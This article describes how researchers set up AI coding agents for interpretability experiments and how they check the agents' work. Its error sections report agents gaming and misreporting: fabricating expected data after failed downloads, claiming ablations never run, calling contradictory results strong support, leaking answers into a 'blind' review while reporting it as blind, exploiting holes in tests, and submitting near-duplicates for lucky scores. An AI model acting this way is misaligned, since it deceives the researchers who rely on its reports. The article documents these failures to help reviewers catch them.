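Some interpretability agents use a fixed set of tools to write a sentence or two about what a feature responds to, rather than writing experiments like those described above. Parkhamchuk and Payne built one for an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. Their agent can look up text that activates a feature, write new examples that should or shouldn't activate it, steer the model and score its own draft explanation. They considered giving it a full notebook but chose fixed tools because they were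 cheaper, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, and left a record that was easier to read.

Unlike most experiments, a task like this can be scored automatically. The score measures how well another language model can use the explanation to predict where the feature will be active. On 27 features the agent averaged 81.6%, slightly below the 83.8% of Delphi, a standard tool that shows a language model some activating examples and asks for the pattern. Human interpretability experts came last with 67.6%, although Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the experts' explanations better. For one feature, the explanation "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on predicting which sentences activate it, while an expert's fuller description, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

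Having a score to aim at changed how the agent worked. In one run it tested four theories about a feature, then stopped investigating and rephrased its explanation 45 times for a 2% improvement. It also rarely used the steering tool because steering didn't raise the score, even though it would have revealed features that mainly affect the model's output. Researchers who hand over feature labelling therefore need to consider whether the score measures what they want.

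Haklay and colleagues' agent falls between these types of system. It designs experiments, such as replacing "gave a drink to" with "talked to" to see whether an attention head responds only to giving. But it picks from a few prepared tools, and a separate program runs the experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls for each component it explained. A simpler version, which received a fixed batch of results and answered in one pass, matched the published explanations about as well. Haklay and colleagues still see an advantage in an agent that can test and revise its ideas, and argue that comparing only the final explanations does not measure this advantage. For a researcher who only needs labels for the parts of a familiar circuit, though, the one-pass version may be enough.

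## How researchers set agents up to run experiments

An agent that designs its own experiments needs more freedom than a fixed set of tools allows, so a researcher must first decide how it will run code. Goodfire says its biggest lesson from using agents for research was to give them "direct, interactive, stateful access to a notebook". "Stateful" means whatever the agent loads or computes stays available for its next step.

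### Keeping the model in memory

A notebook divides a program into cells that run one at a time. A background process called the kernel runs each cell and keeps the results in memory, so the twentieth cell can use a model that the first one loaded an hour earlier. But when a script finishes or stops with an error, the computer clears its memory, so the next run has to load everything again.

Suppose the image generator takes four minutes to load, and the agent makes ten errors in a row before the smiling-face experiment works. An agent using a script loads the model on all eleven runs, which takes 44 minutes. An agent using a notebook loads it once and, after each error, re-runs only the cell that failed. This saves 40 minutes of waiting and of time on an expensive processor. The saving would be trivial for GPT-2, which loads in seconds, and an error that crashes the kernel forces a reload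 even in a notebook.

Keeping everything in memory also allows a mistake that running a fresh script avoids. Steering code usually attaches a hook, a small function that adds *v* to the activations whenever the model runs. If a cell attaches the hook and then fails on a later line, the agent may fix that line and rerun the whole cell. The model then has two hooks, which together add 2*v*. Unless the agent removes them, they will also add 2*v* during the control run. Restarting the kernel and running the finished notebook from top to bottom would expose the problem, but would require another four-minute load.

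Goodfire uses the name Scribe for both its experimenter agent and the notebook tool it released. According to Goodfire's *Scribe* page, the notebook tool works with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. It starts a server that passes the agent's code to the kernel, returns any text, errors and images, and writes both the code and the output to a notebook labelled with the time and a short title. In 2025 Goodfire found that other agents could often only edit the notebook file, so the user had to run the cells and report back. marimo's agent also edited the notebook file at first, but marimo found that this added overhead and gave the agent access to the live kernel instead.

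Goodfire found that agents working with scripts produced near-duplicate files. One project could contain `run_analysis.py`, `run_analysis_new.py`, `run_analysis_parallel.py` and `run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py`. A reviewer then has to work out which file produced the chart, and whether the error that was later fixed affected earlier charts. The automatic record in a notebook addresses this by keeping each chart next to the code that drew it. Because Scribe records everything the agent runs through it, a reviewer can also count how many settings the agent tried before the one in its summary. Code sent through a notebook tool can fall outside an agent's normal permission checks, so the tool needs its own checks.

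Scripts still make sense for long jobs on shared machines. Goodfire's researchers use them for parameter decomposition, a method that splits a model's weights into simpler parts. The *CLAUDE.md* file in that project's repository has instructions for submitting scripts to a computing cluster through a launcher that saves a snapshot of the code for every run. A four-minute load hardly matters in a job that runs overnight, and the snapshot makes the job easier to repeat.

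### What an agent can't find in the code

A developer agent can often learn what it needs from the current code. Goodfire points out that much of what matters in research is elsewhere, such as in a Slack discussion of an earlier result, someone's memory of a failed idea, or the intuitions collaborators build over weeks of conversation. The smiling-face project's files might show that the team reads layer 20, but not that someone tried layer 30 in March and got noise. They are even less likely to show that the supervisor distrusts the smile classifier on faces in profile.

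Researchers try to fill some of these gaps with an instruction file, a text file that the agent reads when it starts work on a project. Claude Code's is called CLAUDE.md. One detailed example is from Clément Dumas, who works on model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that the differences between a model's activations before and after finetuning can reveal what the finetuning was about.

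Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of *Collaborating with Humans on Research Code*, a post on Dumas's website about his instruction file. Dumas gave feedback and added an opening note. The post quotes his rules for research code, along with a section on background tasks that Claude drafted. Claude also wrote the explanations of why the rules work. It wrote, for example, that specific prohibitions help it more than general goals such as writing clean code. That's plausible, but Claude doesn't remember earlier sessions, so it can't have learned this by comparing them. Comparing runs with and without a given rule would give better evidence, but the post reports no such comparison.

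Dumas's first rule for research code is to fail fast. He forbids placeholder values and any code that catches an error and continues with a fallback. Suppose 30 of the 500 saved activations for frowning faces fail to load, and the agent's script fills in zeros. The frowning average shrinks to 94% of its correct length, so subtracting it leaves 6% of that average in *v*. If the average has a length of 100, the leftover has a length of 6, compared with 8 for the true *v*, and it mostly reflects what all the images have in common. The script would still draw a chart, but under Dumas's rule it would have stopped at the first activation that failed to load.

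Goodfire's researchers also want code to crash when something is missing instead of substituting a default. The coding rules in their *CLAUDE.md* begin with "This is research code, not production." In production, a shopping site should usually show a default picture if the right one is missing, because a crash would lose the customer. Coding agents were trained on far more production software than research code, which may be why two teams forbid such defaults. Both teams also ask for assertions, lines that stop the program if a stated condition is false, such as an array having the expected dimensions. Goodfire's researchers discourage large test suites because, they say, people run the code often enough to notice most problems. That argument gets weaker as agents run more of the code unattended.

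Dumas revises his file when something goes wrong. The post quotes eight rules for research code, while the later version in Dumas's *This is research code* has 14. The six additions tell Claude to:

- avoid duplicating code;
- write tests that run the whole pipeline;
- report failing tests instead of deleting them;
- treat an unexpected error as a possible sign of a deeper bug;
- understand an error before trying to fix it;
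- keep debugging code until a test confirms the fix.

Four of the six concern errors that an agent might hide or patch over, which suggests that the original fail-fast rule wasn't enough.

These files contain more about how to work than about what the researchers have learned. Goodfire's lists where to find two papers on the method, with a warning that one may be out of date, but neither file lists ideas that failed. An agent can recover some history from other records. When one of Dumas's collaborators couldn't see how some code had ever run, Claude searched the old versions and found that the results dated from 21 July, three days before someone accidentally deleted a function. But version history won't include a supervisor's doubts about a classifier unless somebody wrote them down. Goodfire concluded in 2025 that even the best instruction file couldn't replace the memory a colleague builds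 up over a project.

### Preparing the environment with Seer

Seer automates more of the preparation. According to its funding application on Manifund, a site where projects seek donations, the library builds on Scribe and Arya Jakkli is its main author. A researcher writes a short program that lists the processor, models, software packages and repositories the agent needs. Seer then rents a machine from the cloud provider Modal, loads the models before the agent starts, and connects the agent to a notebook that the researcher can watch. Because the set-up is a program, other researchers can reproduce it more easily than one installed by hand.

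Seer's developers estimate that an A100, a processor often used for this work, costs about $1 to $2 an hour and that a typical experiment takes 10 to 60 minutes. At those rates, the processor would cost about 17 cents to $2 per experiment, not counting the language model that runs the agent.

Seer's users can give the agent a full notebook or restrict it to functions they have chosen. Its developers recommend the notebook for exploration and the restricted version for controlled experiments, such as measuring how well agents use a particular technique. With a full notebook, an agent may succeed by inventing a different method, which is useful in exploration but spoils a comparison of methods. Seer also includes ready-made code for collecting activations and steering. The steering function works inside a block of code that removes the hook when the test ends, as is usual in Python.

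A less obvious setting hides the name of the model under study. One of Seer's example investigations uses a version of Gemma 2 that other researchers trained to assume that its user is female. The agent has to discover this assumption, but the model's public name ends in "user-female". An agent that saw the name could choose tests to fit it and return a convincing investigation of something it already knew. Hiding the name is an easy precaution against the problem that Haklay and colleagues found with published circuits, though it can't remove what the agent's own model learned in training.

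In another of Seer's examples, which resembles Cameron Berg's experiment with inserted concepts, the researcher still specifies much of the method. The researcher tells the agent to take the vectors from about 70% of the way through the model, confirm that steering works on neutral prompts, and run control trials with nothing inserted. This settles the choice of layer and control, which a reviewer would otherwise have to look for in the agent's code.

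Few of these precautions require Seer. Its funding application says the project could fail if researchers stay with Claude Code and a notebook they set up themselves.

### Several agents on one question

Goodfire first built its experimenter as an assistant that a researcher talks to, then added a version that runs unattended so that several could work at once. Dumas is short of time rather than tokens, so he asks Claude to divide work among subagents, which are further instances that each do part of the job. Some of the extra agents may be critics that look for errors in another agent's work.

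Agents that change the same software can interfere with each other. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler together in early 2026. They worked well in parallel while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could work on a different one. But when they tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, a single enormous task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini then had an established compiler handle most of the files, so that each agent hit different bugs and they could work in parallel again.

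Experiments are easier to divide among agents. One agent can test whether a "smile" vector actually represents weddings while another tests it on cartoons, and neither has to work in the other's notebook. The agents may still compete for hardware, and Goodfire's instruction file limits Claude to eight processors at a time.

The benefit of extra agents depends on how differently they work. If five agents each have an independent 20% chance of finding something useful, at least one succeeds 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If all five try the same idea in the same way, the chance stays close to 20%. False positives also accumulate, as they do in a parameter sweep. If each of the five agents has an independent 5% chance of producing a false positive, at least one does so 23% of the time.

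Copies of one model tend to try the same things. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's answers. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. Anthropic gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of each training example, and the agents reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. Without different starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and scored a little under three times the human result. Most interpretability questions lack the automatic score this task had, but there's no obvious reason copies would be more varied without one.

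This makes agreement between copies a weak form of replication. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of missing the weddings in the smiling-face prompts. Five agents with independent chances would all miss them about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). If every copy instead shares the same blind spot, all five would miss them 30% of the time, and five matching reports would provide little more evidence than one. Anthropic's agents also posted their findings and code to one another, which probably helped the search but would make any later agreement even less informative.

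To replicate a result, a researcher would do better to keep the agents apart and change something that could expose the error. An agent built on another company's model might notice the weddings, but it could easily repeat the mistake if given the same 1,000 prompts. New prompts written by someone who hasn't seen the old ones would be a stronger test, even with the same model.

### What newer models still need

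Accounts from 2026 suggest that agents still need written context, but detailed plans can hinder them. Carlini's agents started each session with no memory of the project, so he told them to keep extensive notes on its current state. When stuck on a bug, they often kept a list of failed approaches. Dumas's and Goodfire's instruction files lack this kind of history. Duplicate code was still common enough with Opus 4.6 that Carlini assigned one agent to merge it.

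Anthropic got worse results when it required each agent to propose ideas, then write a plan, then write the code. Agents left to choose their own order ran small experiments first and put more resources only into ideas that looked promising. Dumas's rules are consistent with this finding because they restrict how Claude handles a failure and leave the order of the experiments open. Anthropic's finding suggests that researchers should specify the controls and the standard of evidence before prescribing the steps.

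Goodfire's Dan Balsam still considers specialised preparation essential. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he says that Silico gives a general agent the infrastructure to study models with over a trillion parameters, instructions written by researchers, a display that lets users trace a result back to its code, and the ability to stay on course during long runs. The claim about infrastructure is the most plausible of these, because few research groups can load a model that large. Balsam bases his view of the written instructions on users' feedback and his own impression of runs lasting a day or two, and he says he hopes to find ways to measure the difference they make.

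## Errors researchers report finding in the agents' work

Researchers report errors in the data, methods and interpretation of experiments run by agents. Some describe a particular run in detail, while others only list the errors they see repeatedly. A reviewer has to open the saved inputs to find errors in the data, compare the code with the plan to find errors in the method, and compare the report with the numbers to find errors in the interpretation.

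### Faults in the data

Goodfire reported in October 2025 that when a bug kept its agents from getting final results, they sometimes generated synthetic data and carried on. In one example, an agent that can't download a dataset draws the log-linear trend it would expect the data to show. A reviewer who sees only the figure has little reason to suspect it, because the agent drew it to look plausible. An assertion that stops the script wouldn't help, since the agent already knows about the failure and works around it. Outside interpretability, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also found that Claude Code occasionally fabricated results when experiments failed.

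Agents can also misread data that loads correctly. In *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), Transluce warns that coding agents may parse data incorrectly, make unjustified assumptions, or pick examples that support a misleading story. The warning is general and concerns the analysis of agents' transcripts rather than activations. Transluce also introduces a tool for catching such mistakes, so it has a reason to stress them. But parsing errors are just as easy to make in interpretability. Suppose the prompts in the smiling-face experiment read "portrait of an old man, smiling" and the script keeps only the text before the comma. Both sets of prompts lose the expression, and *v* contains little besides accidental differences between them. The chart then shows no effect of steering, and a reader can't tell from it that the prompts were cut short.

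Florian Dietz reports that a data-quality fault affected 68% of the runs in *Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty*, and that only one of the eight sub-agents scoring the responses flagged it. He had Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, do most of the work for the study, which is about prompting rather than interpretability. The study tested whether a model is more likely to report a planted instruction, such as one to favour the company's products, after a warning that somebody may have altered its inputs to test it. Claude carried out 400 runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, then gave each sub-agent 50 responses to score.

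That is 272 runs, too many to fit into five batches of 50, so at least six sub-agents must have received affected runs. At least five of those didn't flag the fault. If the affected runs were evenly spread, each sub-agent had about 34. A researcher who went by majority vote would have concluded, by seven to one, that the data was fine.

The published article lists six limitations, including the small sample and the scorers' knowledge of the hypothesis, but it doesn't mention this fault. Dietz says he caught it, so he may have had it corrected before publication.

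### A probe that learned the templates

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a single ordinary line of code can produce a false result. An agent has to find out whether a language model's activations contain information about sarcasm. It writes 20 sarcastic templates, such as "Oh great, another [event]", and 20 sincere ones, such as "I'm looking forward to the [event]". It fills each template with 50 different events, which gives 2,000 prompts. It saves the activations as `X` and the correct labels as `y`, then sets a fifth of the prompts aside for testing:

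```python
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y, test_size=0.2)
```

The line of code that splits the data is at fault because it shuffles individual prompts, so about 40 prompts from each template go into the training set and about 10 into the test set. "Oh great, another meeting" might be in the training set and "Oh great, another wedding" in the test set. The probe scores 99% on the 400 test prompts, none of which it saw in training, but it can do this by recognising the templates' 40 openings without learning anything about sarcasm in general.

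The control is to hold out whole templates:

```python
splitter = StratifiedGroupKFold(n_splits=5)
train, test = next(splitter.split(X, y, groups=template_id))
```

`template_id` records which template each prompt came from, and the split keeps all 50 prompts from a template together. The agent now trains the probe on 32 templates and tests it on the other eight, four of each kind. The score drops to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

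Even the 62% score may be luck, because the 400 test prompts come from only eight templates and the probe will tend to get all the prompts from a template right or all of them wrong. Getting five of the eight templates right would give a score of about 62%, and guessing at random on each template would do at least that well 36% of the time. The agent should hold out each fifth of the templates in turn, and probably write more templates.

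A common control would have missed the problem. Researchers often shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and check that its score falls to chance. If the agent shuffles labels among individual prompts, the score does fall to about 50%, because each template then has a mixture of labels and recognising the template no longer helps. Randomly assigning one label to each whole template would reveal the error, because with the original split the probe would still score about 99% on the random labels.

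Leaking test data into training is a known weakness of agents that run whole research projects. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined it as one of four failure modes in such systems. Kasirzadeh (2025) reports in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* that the two open-source systems the three researchers tested, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, looked at test data during training. The sarcasm example would be harder to catch, because no test prompt appears in the training set and a search for duplicates would find nothing.

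### Changes to the method

Dietz and Claude had agreed, and written down, that sub-agents would score the 400 responses by reading the experiment's design and then using their judgement. Claude wrote a scoring script anyway, and Dietz had to intervene. He attributes this to default habits. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes something similar in four attempts to have agents produce a machine-learning paper from start to finish. The agents favoured defaults from their training data and drifted from the plan when they had trouble carrying it out. Writing a decision in a file helps, but somebody still has to check that the code follows it.

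Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) present the best collection of such cases in interpretability in *The Story is Not the Science*. They built a research agent on Scribe, gave it 20 interpretability projects, and had a second agent check its work by reading and running the code. They applied the same checks to ten repositories written by people.

In one project, on how a model predicts acronyms, the research agent measured how well its circuit worked and reported a correlation of 0.66. The checking agent repeated the evaluation three times and got 0.72, a difference of more than 8% each time. The research agent's code had used only the first 20 examples (`examples[:20]`), although the instructions called for the whole dataset. The full dataset gave a better score, so the research agent gained nothing from the limit, which may have been left over from a quick trial. But the report didn't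 mention it, so a reader couldn't know that the figure came from 20 examples or whether those 20 were typical.

In another project, the research agent was looking for circuits related to uncertainty and switched to GPT-2 Medium. Human reviewers criticised it for not justifying the choice. The code changed models only if the first one failed to load, so the reason for the switch was technical rather than scientific. Dumas's fail-fast rule forbids this kind of fallback, and a circuit found in GPT-2 Medium may not exist in the model the researcher asked about.

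An unjustified assumption can be harder to spot than a change of plan, because there may be no written decision to compare it with. In a project on unanswerable questions, Bai and colleagues' research agent never explicitly justified the size of its final circuit. Adding components usually lets a circuit reproduce more of the model's behaviour, so a researcher who is free to choose the size can make almost any circuit look adequate.

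In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan, who also worked on the study with Bai, described agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code contained none, or that presented non-causal checks as causal validation. One agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had been given, so any component on the list would pass regardless of what it does inside the model.

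### Conclusions the numbers don't support

Goodfire found its agents "biased toward optimism" when they interpreted results. One agent, for example, described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". F1 measures how well a classifier finds the positive cases in a dataset. It combines precision, the share of the classifier's positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the real positives that it finds:

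F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and how good 0.5 is depends on the share of positives in the data. A classifier that always answers "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to that share. If half the inputs are positive, it gets an F1 of 0.67, so a probe that scores 0.5 does worse than always answering "yes". If a third are positive, it gets exactly 0.5. If only one in 100 is positive, it gets 0.02, and a probe's score of 0.5 would be evidence of a real signal. Goodfire treats its example as a negative result. A reviewer needs the share of positives to judge whether that's right, and the agent should have reported it next to the score.

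A better method's performance can also serve as the baseline. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher left Claude Opus 4.6 running overnight to improve SAE designs on artificial data with about 16,000 known features. The best earlier design had an F1 of 0.88, but a simple probe reached 0.97 on the same data. Claude eventually matched the probe, with occasional help. The researcher warns that the improvement may not carry over to real language models. In the comments, he agrees that some of the improvement probably came from trying many ideas and keeping the lucky ones.

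Goodfire uses the term "p-hacking" for the F1 example and for selective reporting, such as a write-up that emphasises the one input in 100 with a positive result. Even if the agent describes that result accurately, it could easily be due to chance, as could the best setting in a large sweep.

Agents also mistake bugs for breakthroughs, which Goodfire calls "eureka"-ing. An agent makes an error that produces 100% accuracy and accepts the result. This would happen in the sarcasm experiment if the agent left the word "sarcastic" in the text of every sarcastic prompt. An experienced researcher who saw a perfect score would look for a bug. The 99% score from the shared templates should be checked in the same way, even though it's easier to believe.

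Claude made the opposite error in the SAE project. A bug kept one experiment from testing the intended idea, and Claude confidently declared that the idea didn't work. When the researcher told it to check whether the code was actually running, Claude found the mistake and repeated the experiment. This kind of error could do more lasting damage than a false discovery, because somebody will probably try to build on a discovery, but people have little reason to return to an idea that apparently failed. If a score stays the same to the last decimal place, the setting being tested may never have taken effect.

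In Bai and colleagues' study, the research agent drew a conclusion that its own results contradicted when it replicated work on indirect object identification, the task of working out who receives something, for which researchers had already found a circuit in GPT-2. The agent measured how much of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one remained when only the circuit was working. A circuit that explained the behaviour would keep close to 100% of that preference. This one kept −4.2%, so on average the model slightly preferred the wrong name. The agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published work, which seems likely because its conclusion fits the literature much better than it fits the experiment.

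Memory is a less obvious explanation in the open-ended projects, which had no known answer. In the project on unanswerable questions, the agent claimed that a circuit was important even though removing it had 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. In the project on multilingual instructions, the agent reported a neuron's support value of +0.13 as if it were an average over the whole task. Human reviewers found that the value came from translation alone, which the checking agent had missed.

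### Mistakes and misreporting

These errors differ in whether the agent reports its work accurately. With the sarcasm probe, the agent could truthfully write that it had shuffled 2,000 prompts, trained on 80% of them and scored 99% on the rest. Its conclusion would be wrong, but a careful reader could work out why. An agent that claims an ablation it never ran has misreported its work, even if the ablation would have succeeded. Misreporting counts as overselling when it makes work look more complete, correct or verified than it is.

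| What the agent did | Who reported it, and the model | Mistake or misreporting? |
|---|---|---|
| Drew the trend it expected in place of missing data | Goodfire; no model named | Misreporting, unless the agent labelled the figure as invented |
| Overlooked a fault in 68% of the runs | Dietz; Claude Opus 4.6 | Mistake |
| Scored only the first 20 examples | Bai and colleagues; an agent built on Scribe | Misreporting, because the agent left the limit out of its report |
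| Claimed ablations that weren't in the code | Tan, in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*; no model named | Misreporting |
| Called −4.2% strong support | Bai and colleagues; an agent built on Scribe | Misreporting of the conclusion; the number itself was available |
| Took a bug's 100% accuracy for a discovery | Goodfire; no model named | Mistake |
| Rejected an idea that its code had never tested | *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*; Claude Opus 4.6 | Mistake |

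Misreporting need not be deliberate. An agent that writes its report from the plan, without checking which steps it completed, may describe ablations it never ran. Whatever the cause, reviewers can catch these errors by reading the code as well as the report.

Some errors are harder to explain as carelessness. Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, used Claude to write a theoretical paper and found that it had adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors, according to his account, which a reader quotes in the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Schwartz asked for an uncertainty band that combined three kinds of variation. Claude dropped one kind as too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. When he had earlier asked it to look for remaining mistakes, it had found none. Schwartz writes that Claude "faked results, hoping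 I wouldn't notice". He could check the changes against his instructions, but he was inferring what Claude hoped.

Human researchers make most of these errors too, including p-hacking. *Do a sanity check on your experiments* (Reiter, 2025) describes a project that tried to reproduce experiments from five papers and found problems in every one, such as code bugs or wrongly reported numbers. Bai and colleagues also found problems in human-written interpretability repositories. One lacked the code for its probes and for its tests against attacks, although the paper reported results for both. Another contained a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket.

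When an agent fails to reproduce a paper, the paper may be at fault. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a study of social-science replications, traces each discrepancy to its source and separates the agents' errors from human errors, such as a paper contradicting its own code.

Invented data is the clearest difference between agents' errors and those of human researchers. People do fabricate results, but it's a serious offence that can end a career, and few would plot the trend they expected and give it to a supervisor merely because a download failed. An agent may do so on a routine task, with nothing obvious to gain. A reviewer used to human colleagues might check an agent's statistics without asking whether the dataset had loaded.

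### Why caught errors don't give an error rate

Goodfire doesn't give the total number of attempts behind its agents' errors or successes, and the SAE researcher doesn't say how many experiments Claude ran, so an error rate can't be calculated from either account. By contrast, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe overselling in 1.8% of the 4,788 coding sessions in one collection.

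The lists also leave out errors that nobody noticed. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes several runs at Arcadia Impact, a research organisation, in which groups of four to six Claude agents worked on AI safety problems for about 16 hours. The researcher at first judged one run a success, and its score had risen steadily. When the team branched off copies of the agents' conversations and questioned them, it found that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the score was "noise-dominated" and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row, hoping for a lucky result. The researcher had also written off another run in which the same questioning turned up some useful work.

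Reviewers also find some kinds of error more easily than others. As an invented example, suppose agents make 20 errors that make a result look too good and 20 that hide a real effect. Reviewers examine exciting results closely and catch 16 of the first kind, but they rarely reopen failed ideas, so they catch only two of the second. Of the 18 errors caught, 89% would be optimistic, even though the agents made both kinds equally often. Goodfire's view that agents lean towards optimism may well be correct, and the −4.2% case supports it, but a list of caught errors would look much the same even if agents had no such tendency.

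How often agents misbehave also depends on the task. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt says he often gives agents very hard tasks whose results are difficult to check and leaves them running unattended for long periods, and that this probably makes misbehaviour more common and more visible. He expects far fewer problems when somebody works closely with an agent on ordinary software. Open-ended interpretability work is closer to Greenblatt's use than to ordinary software, but some interpretability tasks, such as saving activations from a familiar model, are not, so a single misbehaviour rate for the whole field would hide this difference.

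Researchers can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting some and counting how many the reviewers find. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) planted 36 errors in a paper written by an agent and gave machine-learning researchers an hour to look for problems. If reviewers in such a test found 12 of the 36, along with five errors that nobody had planted, the paper would contain about 15 unplanted errors in all, provided that both kinds were equally easy to find. That assumption may not hold, because the team planted its errors by changing the paper, so a reviewer could find them by comparing the text with the code. In the sarcasm experiment, this comparison would not reveal a problem, because the agent did what it said and the text and code would match.

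## How researchers check the work, and what the checks miss

Checking an agent's experiment can take one typed question or several days of rebuilding the work from scratch. Goodfire wrote in 2025 that human verification was the main bottleneck to running more experiments with agents, so researchers have a reason to try quick checks first. The table lists the checks they report, as applied to the smiling-face experiment, roughly from least to most effort.

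| Check | What it takes | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent whether it is sure | One message | A shortcut the agent knows it took | Too many weddings in the prompts, if the agent never looked |
| Have a second agent criticise the work | Some computing time, and reading the criticism | A control the report mentions but the code lacks | Anything both models overlook |
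| Test the tests | Planting a few errors on purpose | A length check that never runs | A problem nobody thought of testing for |
| Approve the steps before they run | Reading each step | A bad rule for what counts as a smile | A bug in code outside the listed steps |
| Read the code and the inputs | Hours, and knowledge of the method | A random vector left at length 55 instead of 8 | Whatever the reader doesn't know to look for |
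| Run the experiment again | Processor time, or days if somebody rewrites it | A result that depended on a hook left in memory | A mistake that repeats every time |

### Asking the agent

In *agents*, his public notes on using coding agents for machine-learning research, Matteo Saponati recommends asking the agent a second time whether it is sure of its reasoning. He has seen agents correct themselves several times after this question. They typically begin with "The honest answer is" and then reveal a hack or an important assumption.

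The question works when the agent has the relevant fact. An agent that filled in zeros for 30 missing activations has that step in its transcript and may report it. An agent that never opened the prompts can't report the weddings in them, and will probably say it is sure. The question also implies that something is wrong, so an agent might abandon a correct result to agree with the person asking. A researcher can get some idea of how much this matters by asking the same question about an experiment known to be sound.

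When an agent says it has finished but offers no test, measurement or picture in support, Saponati writes in his notes that he asks what evidence proves the work is right. He also tells the agent to run the smallest meaningful check and report the exact result. The researcher then has an output to open, which matters because *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes agents that falsely claimed to have approval from review agents.

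### A second agent as critic

Goodfire has used critic agents in several ways. One critic reads the finished experiment and lists errors, weak methods and other limitations. Another critic watches the session as it happens and intervenes when the agent tries to take a shortcut. Researchers can also ask a different model about the session in a separate conversation. In Goodfire's example of this, GPT-5 read the transcripts of a Claude Code session and found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

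A critic that runs while the agent works could catch an invented dataset before the agent bases charts on it. A critic that runs at the end can compare the whole report with the code and detect when the report describes an ablation the agent never ran. Goodfire doesn't say what GPT-5 found, how many errors it missed, or how often it objected to correct code, so the example shows only that the method can work.

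Goodfire uses a different model to check the work because models have different strengths. Saponati recommends mixing models because each has different background knowledge. He also likes Codex's built-in review command because it seems to review the work afresh, although it can use a lot of tokens. Even a copy of the same model may do better without the long conversation that led the first agent to its conclusion.

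But the researcher has to see what the critic was given. *The serious people are in War Mode* describes asking Claude to arrange blind reviews, in which a sub-agent compared two datasets and had to guess which behaviour one of them showed. Claude frequently put the answer in the file name, asking the sub-agent what behaviour was "systematically expressed in examples-of-sycophancy.jsonl". Claude then often reported that the review had been blind. Reading the one message Claude sent to the sub-agent would have exposed the problem, but questioning Claude about the method wouldn't have, because it could explain blind review correctly when asked.

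Feedback from language models can also be too mild. An experienced interpretability researcher who mentors newcomers says that models are bad at criticising the person they are talking to, and advises newcomers to pretend that somebody else produced the work and ask for brutal feedback. Some of the criticism may then be unfair, but a researcher can dismiss an unfair objection more easily than find an error the model didn't mention.

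### Testing the tests

David Bau, who runs an interpretability group at Northeastern University, has two rules for working with coding agents: automate the tests, then test the tests. In *Vibe Coding* (2025), he describes applying them to a web page that draws fractals, so his experience is evidence about software rather than interpretability. He deliberately stopped reading the code in detail. Claude Code expanded the page from 780 lines to more than 13,600, made it much faster, and let it zoom in much further.

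Bau found that without automated tests, the agent worked for about five minutes, returned something broken and waited for him to say so. With a good test, it could check itself and work for about 30 minutes. But it was also good at finding holes in the tests, and produced "stupid solutions" that passed without doing what he wanted. He responded partly by measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Claude's first coverage tool wrongly reported 100%. Bau told Claude to find out why, but when the work got difficult, Claude kept giving up on the grounds that coverage was already 100%.

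Bau's tests missed a problem that a reader reported in a comment, which was that the page showed only a black screen on his PC. Bau replied that he had been testing on a Mac. He also found that tests "catch bugs but not bloat", and eventually went through the code once himself to remove confusing parts that were misleading the agent.

Tests can also miss much of what a knowledgeable reviewer cares about. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software project maintainers reviewed agent-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests, and would have rejected many of them. METR points out that the agents had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, so the result doesn't show that agents write worse code than people.

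Both of Bau's rules apply to the mechanical part of an experiment. Suppose the agent has written a check that the steering vector and the random vector have the same length. The researcher can test the check by deliberately passing in a random vector of the wrong length, such as 55, and seeing whether the script stops.

Planting a known answer tests more of the pipeline. The researcher adds an invented vector *p* to the saved activations of all 500 smiling faces and has the agent's code compute the difference again:

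(smiling average + *p*) − frowning average = *v* + *p*

The result should therefore change by exactly *p*. If it changes by −*p*, the code subtracts the averages in the wrong order. If it changes by 0.94*p*, the code has probably left *p* out of about 30 of the 500 faces. But the test can't detect a bad choice of prompts.

### Approving the steps before they run

Transluce developed Analysis Plans because reviewing everything a coding agent did is tedious, and the important decisions about method are hard to find among hundreds of lines of logs. The agent has to write its analysis as a short program made of steps, which a person can inspect in a web interface called Docent. The tool analyses transcripts of what AI agents did, such as their attempts at programming problems, rather than activations.

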